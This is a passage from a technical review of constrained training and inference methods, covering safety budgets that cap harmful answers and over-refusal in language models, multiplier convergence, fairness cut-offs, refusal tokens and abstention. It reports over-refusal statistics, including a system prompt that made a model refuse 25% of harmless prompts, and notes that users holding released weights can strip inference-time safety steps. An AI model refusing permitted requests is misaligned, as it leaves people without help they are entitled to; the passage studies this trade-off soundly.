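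The larger experiments missed in the other direction. A 3-billion-parameter driving model had to satisfy each of three safety rules in 99% of cases. On difficult test scenes it stayed within the drivable area 92.8% of the time, better than the 88.7% for the summed reward but well short of 99%. In a test on school mathematics, the models learned to give short solutions subject to a minimum rate of correct answers:

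| Model size | Required accuracy | Test accuracy, summed reward | Test accuracy, separate standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

All the models met the requirement on the training problems. The drop on new problems is almost ten points for the 3-billion-parameter model, though Girgis and colleagues call it a small shift. They also warn that one impossible limit can completely stop progress on the others.

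Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, had proposed separate standardisation a month earlier for rewards with fixed weights. With two answers and two 0-or-1 rewards, GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71 whether the better answer earns one more reward than the other or two more. Separate standardisation gives ±1.41 when the better answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither. When Liu, Dong and colleagues left out the division in training a model to use software tools, convergence did not improve, and the model failed to learn the required output format. Setting s = 1 may therefore cause problems of its own. *SafeDojo* (2026) has since used separate standardisation to train robot models under a safety limit.

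### Results with both repairs

Han corrected the level of the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. The function maps each raw score to the rate of harm or refusal among labelled answers with similar scores. These labelled answers came from a training run without a budget. About 200 labels per question reduced the scorer's bias to about 0.01.

The corrected scores go only into the penalty and the multiplier's update. A step function gives many different scores the same value, so using it in the rest of the reward would create ties within groups and erase part of the ranking. When Han tried this with Jev, test harm was 7.0%, compared with 5.7% when the rest of the reward kept the raw scores.

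The policy was Qwen3-VL-2B, which gave harmful answers to 17.1% of the test prompts before training. The test used 1,037 adversarial prompts from four benchmarks, and another model, Qwen3.8-Max, labelled the answers. Each row averages three seeds.

| Advantages | Budget | Harmful answers | Over-refusal, 100 held-out prompts | Final multipliers (harm, refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | None | 8.9% | 1.3% | n/a |
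| Standardised separately | Raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10, 2.42 |
| Standardised separately | Corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92, 0.00 |
| Undivided | None | 13.1% | 2.3% | n/a |
| Undivided | Raw scores | 11.9% | 1.3% | 2.96, 2.90 |
| Undivided | Corrected scores | 6.1% | 4.0% | 2.48, 0.01 |

The first three rows are directly comparable, because separate standardisation without a budget is ordinary GRPO. Adding the raw budget lowered harm by only 1.3 points, while correcting the scores lowered it by another 2.8. Together, the two changes reduced harm from 8.9% to 4.8%, with an improvement in every seed. The improvement was largest for attacks that put the harmful request in the image, where harm fell from 10.1% to 5.1%.

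Over-refusal rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on the 100 held-out prompts, which look risky but are harmless. These rates amount to about one and four refusals, too few to measure the increase precisely. A rise is expected, though, because the refusal multiplier was at zero, so the budget does not penalize refusals until they approach 10%. On a pooled set of 400 harmless queries, which seems to combine these prompts with 300 easier ones, over-refusal was at most 2%.

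A system prompt telling the untrained model to decline harmful requests lowered harm to 5.0%, almost as far as training with the budget did. But the model then refused 25% of the 100 held-out prompts and 7.3% of the pooled set. The main advantage of training with the budget is therefore that it avoids over-refusal.

### Whether 10% in the budget means 10% in use

Ordinary GRPO without a budget was already under 10% on the test prompts, so the 4.8% does not show that the budget reaches its target. The limit applied to the training prompts, which were harder. Han had picked 120 harmful prompts on which the untrained model's four sampled answers included both harmful and harmless ones.

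Even on the training prompts, the harm rate did not settle at the 10% limit. In the one run with a label for every training answer, it was 3.2% over the last 20 steps, and the corrected scores stayed within 3 points of the labelled rates. The multiplier should therefore have been falling by at least about 0.02 per step when training stopped. With more steps, it would have fallen further and harm might have risen back toward the limit, but 80 steps are too few to tell.

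Tightening the budget did reduce harm. In single runs with Jev as the scorer, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% gave test harm of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. The 20% limit had practically no effect, because the model met it without a penalty. The 5% run missed its target, and its multiplier was still rising at step 80.

Using the final multiplier as a fixed penalty weight did not reproduce the result. The 10% run ended with a harm multiplier of 1.42, but a fixed weight of 1.42 left harm at 12.0%. A fixed weight of 2, close to the highest value the multiplier reached during the run, gave 8.1%. In a run this short, the result depends on the multiplier's values throughout training.

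The measured rate also depends on the attacks and on the judge. On HADES, a benchmark of optimised images not used in training, the corrected budget reduced harm from 28.9% to 12.8%, which is still above 10%. For the run with undivided advantages that scored 7.1% with the main judge, a second judge that could see the images gave a rate of 12.6%. One human annotator labelled 200 answers and agreed more with the main judge. The main judge also supplied the labels for the correction, which could have favoured the corrected models, but labels from a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave nearly the same result (6.6% instead of 6.1%).

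A model of 2 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the only larger model tested, with 8 billion, already met the budget. In that test, the corrected multiplier stayed at zero, as it should, while training with the uncorrected budget raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%.

### Does the multiplier settle at all?

The three resting states describe where a multiplier can stop, but it may never stop. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the problem with a game in which one player picks x to maximise x·y and the other picks y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size α at the same time,

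x ← x + α·y and y ← y − α·x

then x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + α² at every step. With α = 0.1, the players are about 64% further from the solution after 100 steps. They circle it and drift outward.

A language model and its multiplier interact in a similar way. The KL penalty makes the problem better behaved for the model, but the objective is still linear in the multiplier. The usual guarantees cover only an average over training, while developers normally deploy the last model.

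Li and colleagues replace the current violation g_t in the multiplier's update with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which extrapolates the latest change. If the violation has fallen from 0.06 to 0.02, the ordinary update still raises the multiplier, but the extrapolated value is −0.02, so the new update lowers it. They prove that the last model approaches the solution, or a neighbourhood of it if the updates are inexact. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, their version met the safety limit while the ordinary one became less safe. They chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable, so the experiment doesn't show how common instability is at normal settings.

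An older method avoids alternating between training the model and adjusting the multiplier λ. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) use a known formula for the ideal distribution of answers at any given λ, the same formula from which DPO starts. This lets them find the best λ before training, using stored answers from the original model, and then train once with λ fixed. They require the average safety score to improve by a chosen margin, and prove that any shortfall from that margin is at most proportional to the safety scorer's error.

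That proof assumes a model that can represent any distribution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, drop this assumption. If ν is the network's error in approximating an arbitrary distribution, both the constraint and the objective can be off by an amount proportional to √ν, so halving that amount requires cutting ν to a quarter. They tested safety improvement targets from 3 to 9 points on a 7-billion-parameter model. The one-shot method tended to fall short of the small targets and overshoot the large ones. Starting from the one-shot value of λ, then alternating between training the model and updating λ, came closer to the targets. Their theory doesn't explain this advantage, since its error bound for the one-shot method is no looser than its bound for the alternating method.

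Du and colleagues prove bounds on how much a version of DPO with a multiplier can violate its constraint. They object that Huang and colleagues' guarantee assumes the best model under the estimated costs is feasible, which is hard to verify.

Better convergence does not correct a biased scorer in any of these methods, but the margins in the 2024 and 2025 work suggest a partial remedy. If the scorer's bias is constant, it cancels when the limit applies to the change from the original model, because (h + b) − (h₀ + b) = h − h₀, where h and h₀ are the true rates for the trained and original models and b is the bias. For example, if the scorer reports 18% refusals when the true rate is 2%, allowing a rise of 8 points sets the limit at a reported 26%, or a true 10%. Han tried this limit with undivided advantages. The refusal multiplier went to zero, as it should, but harm ended at 9.5%, compared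 with 7.1% when isotonic regression corrected both scores. Harm was probably higher because the bias in the harm scores was not constant. The scores were 24 points too low early in training, but only 2 points too low over the whole run.

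## Is it better to impose the constraint after training?

For classifiers on tabular data, imposing the constraint after training has worked at least as well as building it into training, if the decision is allowed to depend on a person's group. The developer counts the trained model's actual decisions and adjusts them, so there is no surrogate gap. For language models, the equivalent methods still depend on an automatic judge, and most of them multiply the computation needed for each answer.

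### A separate cut-off for each group

The simplest method, threshold adjustment, keeps the model's scores and chooses a cut-off for each group so that the true rates match. Lowering group B's cut-off by t has the same effect as adding t to B's scores. Gradient descent couldn't make that change in the first section because the slope was zero. Threshold adjustment chooses only one number per group, so it can sort the scores and try every cut-off without using a slope.

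Suppose the bank wants to accept three of five people in each group of the ten-score example. Four of A's scores tie at 0.5, so a cut-off can accept none, four or all five. In B, it can accept none, one or all five. The only rates the groups can share are 0% and 100%. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) handles ties by accepting people exactly at the cut-off with a set probability:

- In A, the cut-off is 0.5 and each person at 0.5 has a 3/4 chance, so the bank accepts 4 × 3/4 = 3 people on average.
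- In B, the cut-off is −0.5. The bank accepts the person at 2 and gives each person at −0.5 a 1/2 chance, so it accepts 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 3 people on average.

Randomization is unnecessary when no scores are tied. If A's four scores were 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, a cut-off of 0.505 would accept exactly three.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) worked out the method for error rates in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equality of opportunity requires equal acceptance rates among people with positive labels, which needs only one cut-off per group. Equalised odds also requires equal acceptance rates among people with negative labels, and one cut-off can rarely match both rates. The solution is generally to use two cut-offs in a group and decide by lottery for everyone between them. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that everyone in the lottery has the same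 chance of acceptance whatever their score, while people with almost the same score on either side of a cut-off are treated differently.

Cut-offs also have sampling error. If the bank sets them to accept half of a sample of 1,000 people from each group, the groups' true acceptance rates will typically differ by about 2 percentage points. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) allows for this by using a stricter limit. It proves that the true unfairness then stays under the original limit with a chosen probability, as long as the original limit isn't too small for the amount of data.

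### Cruz and Hardt's comparison

Researchers have widely assumed that imposing the constraint after training, because it is so simple, is inferior to imposing it during training. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still states that training-time methods typically achieve the best trade-off between fairness and usefulness. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested that belief on a large scale in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* and found no support for it.

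*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* argues that two flaws distorted earlier comparisons. Researchers often required exact equality from threshold adjustment but only approximate equality from other methods, which reduces accuracy less. They also compared methods built on different base models, so a method could look better only because its base model was better.

To fix the first flaw, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the most accurate cut-offs for any permitted gap. To fix the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and chooses the most accurate group cut-offs, with no fairness limit. The result shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

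They compared 20 algorithms: four ordinary ones, including gradient boosting and neural networks, and 16 combinations of these with five fairness methods. Cruz had helped to develop one of the five, FairGBM. They trained 50 versions of each algorithm in each of 11 scenarios drawn from six datasets, for a total of 11,000 models. Five datasets came from a US census survey and had 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each. The goal was equalised odds across racial groups.

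In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the one that was most accurate on validation data, and adjusted its cut-offs for each permitted gap. On test data, that model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. Finding the cut-offs usually took seconds once the scores were available, while two of the training-time methods took 10 to 100 times as long to fit as the base model.

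Fairness training can still be useful. On three of the five census datasets with four racial groups, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may gain accuracy simply by using more computation. The two-group scenarios are also weak tests, because the best models already had gaps below 10 percentage points on four of the census datasets, and below 1 point on two of those.

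A theorem from Hardt and colleagues' 2016 paper helps to explain the result: if scores are close to the true probabilities, adjusting their cut-offs is close to the best that any method can do under equalised odds. Gradient boosting probably produces such scores on large tabular datasets. Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text, where scores may be less accurate, and they mention constructed examples in which threshold adjustment is not optimal. They also didn't test demographic parity, although *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) notes that the ideal classifier under demographic parity also uses a cut-off for each group.

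Adjusting the cut-offs can't improve the scores themselves. Suppose that, at a false-positive rate of 10%, the scores let a bank approve 80% of group A's reliable borrowers but only 50% of group B's. To treat the groups exactly equally at that false-positive rate, the bank must approve only 50% of group A's reliable borrowers too. Better data about group B would help both groups.

### When the decision can't use the group

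The more serious objection is that the method requires knowing each person's group at decision time. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code (2011) forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

If the group is merely unknown, a second model can predict it. In the 2024 framework, each person's cut-off depends on their predicted probability of belonging to each group. If the values for A and B are 0.6 and 0.4, someone with a 70% chance of belonging to A and a 30% chance of belonging to B faces a cut-off of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The guarantee in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* also covers this case, but the developer still needs data with known groups to set the rule. Cruz and Hardt's cut-offs used race directly, so their results don't show how well adjustment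 works without it.

### Layers that correct a whole batch

A projection layer builds the correction into the network. The layer Troxell and colleagues presented in May 2026 replaces a batch of outputs with the closest set that satisfies the constraint. It is differentiable almost everywhere, so the network can train with it in place. During training, it removes any part of the gradient that would change a gap already at its limit.

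With two groups, the layer shifts every score in a group by the same amount. Suppose a batch has equal numbers from each group, their average scores differ by 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.1. The layer lowers every score in the higher group by 0.2 and raises every score in the lower group by 0.2. Within a batch, it therefore works like setting a separate cut-off for each group, and it also needs the group labels.

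But the layer equalises average scores instead of acceptance rates. On the ten scores, both groups' averages are already 0, so the layer changes nothing and the acceptance rates still differ by 0.6. Troxell and colleagues acknowledge that they replace decisions with averages because a constraint on decisions would be neither convex nor differentiable. In classification, their layer enforces the linear surrogate exactly but leaves the surrogate gap unchanged.

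The layer solves the problem again for each batch, so average scores stay within the tolerance even on data unlike the training data. For small batches, where a strict limit would distort the predictions too much, Troxell and colleagues use a multiplier that keeps adjusting while the model is in use. They prove that the average gap per batch, weighted by batch size, eventually falls to the tolerance or below. Under their bound, halving the excess over the tolerance takes 16 times as many batches.

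That average can be small even when the overall gap is large. The two batches in the first section's example were fair separately but not together, and their average gap would be zero. A bank that decides on one applicant at a time has no gap to measure within a batch.

Troxell and colleagues tested five image networks on two tasks, detecting smiles in CelebA photographs and judging whether a person is over 30. Networks trained with the layer were 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than networks given the same projection only after training. Fixed penalties heavy enough to meet the limit left accuracy near 50% on CelebA. The gain suggests that training-time methods may have an advantage on images that Cruz and Hardt didn't find on tabular data. However, the study didn't compare the layer with cut-offs chosen to equalise decisions.

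Small batches reduced accuracy. One network's accuracy on CelebA was 88.9% with batches of 128 and 75% to 77% with batches of 4. Troxell and colleagues say the multiplier version was slightly more accurate at the smallest batch sizes, but according to the rule in their algorithm, the higher figures are for the strict version.

### Steering a frozen language model

Language models have a close equivalent of threshold adjustment. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trains a model to begin each answer with a marker for refusing or responding. The operator then chooses a threshold T, and the model refuses whenever the refusal marker's probability exceeds T. To cap over-refusal at 2%, an operator could run 1,000 harmless requests and set T at the 21st-highest probability, so that only 20 exceed it. According to the paper, a refusal marker doesn't guarantee that a refusal follows. The threshold also doesn't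 cap harmful answers.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, from July 2026, limits average harm without changing the model's weights. Its method, LARA, has the model write 20 answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest value of

r − λ·c

where r and c score helpfulness and harm, as in Safe RLHF. LARA chooses λ beforehand from 2,000 prompts with 20 stored answers each. It gives each answer a weight proportional to e^((r − λc)/β). The weighted average cost can only fall as λ rises, so a binary search finds the λ that meets the limit. LARA then repeats the calculation on resampled prompts and uses a value near the top of the resulting range, as a precaution.

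The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B, where lower costs mean less harm:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

The model met every achievable limit, but the last row shows a drawback of freezing it, which is that selection can't return an answer the model rarely writes. The theory describes a random draw that favours high values, whereas LARA always takes the highest of 20, so the close match is partly an empirical finding. The limit applies to average cost, as in Safe RLHF, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

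The results depend heavily on the judge. When separate reward and cost models scored the answers, LARA's were more helpful than SafeDPO's and competitive on harm, though Safe RLHF had the best balance overall. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same methods, changing λ hardly affected helpfulness or harmlessness. The paper argues that GPT-4o-mini conflates the two qualities, since its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but it is also possible that raising λ mostly improves what cost models measure.

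### Abstaining when the limit is in doubt

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, limits the probability of a bad answer separately for each prompt. The method, from February 2026, targets false answers, but the same procedure would work for harmful ones. The model answers a prompt repeatedly and an automatic verifier labels each answer valid or invalid. After n answers, the true invalid rate is within

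√[ln(2·log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n)]

of the measured rate, with probability 1 − δ for all n at once. If the whole range is at or below the limit, the system returns the next answer the model writes. If the whole range is above the limit, or the question is still open after a maximum number of answers, the system abstains.

Mohandas tested Llama-3.3-70B with a 40% limit on invalid answers, δ = 0.05 and at most 40 answers per prompt. The system answered all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, many of which had no knowable answer. None of the answers it returned were invalid. Mohandas says this holds by construction, but a certificate for that limit allows up to 40% of answers to be invalid.

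The reported sample counts don't fit the formula either. Even if every answer is valid, certifying a 40% limit takes at least 17 answers, but the average for easy questions was 9.3. Rejecting a prompt takes at least 7, but the average for hard questions was 6.1. The experiment must have used a different rule from the one in the proof, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Certifying a realistic limit such as 5% would take about 1,220 valid answers in a row, and with a maximum of 40 answers, the method cannot certify any limit below about 26%. Much of this requirement comes from a cautious formula that allows testing to stop at any time. A test with a sample size fixed in advance could certify 5% from 59 valid answers.

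Returning a new, unchecked answer is also odd when the verifier has just approved many others. If the verifier were perfect, returning an approved answer would eliminate invalid answers after a few attempts. An imperfect verifier can approve invalid answers, but it also makes the certificate unreliable. If it misses half of all harmful answers and raises no false alarms, a prompt that produces harmful answers 8% of the time appears to do so 4% of the time, and enough samples will certify it under a 5% limit. Mohandas names the reliance on automatic checks as an important limitation.

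Abstaining on a harmless request is also a form of over-refusal. A developer with limits on both harm and refusals would have to count each such abstention against the refusal limit.

### What each method costs in use

| Method | Extra work in use | Abstains? | Works from the weights alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group cut-offs | One comparison per person | No | No |
| Projection layer | A small optimisation per batch | No | No |
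| LARA, best of 20 | 19 more answers, plus reward and cost scores for all 20 | No | No |
| Chance-constrained inference, 5% limit | At least 1,220 checked answers per prompt | Yes | No |
| Constraint imposed in training | None | No | Yes |

The last column matters to developers who publish their models' weights. The methods in the first four rows run as extra steps around the network, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave those steps out. They can also disable the refusal threshold by setting T to 1. Developers who release their weights therefore have to rely on training, while those who keep them private can combine training with a later correction. Further fine-tuning can also weaken the protection that training provides, as it did in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments.
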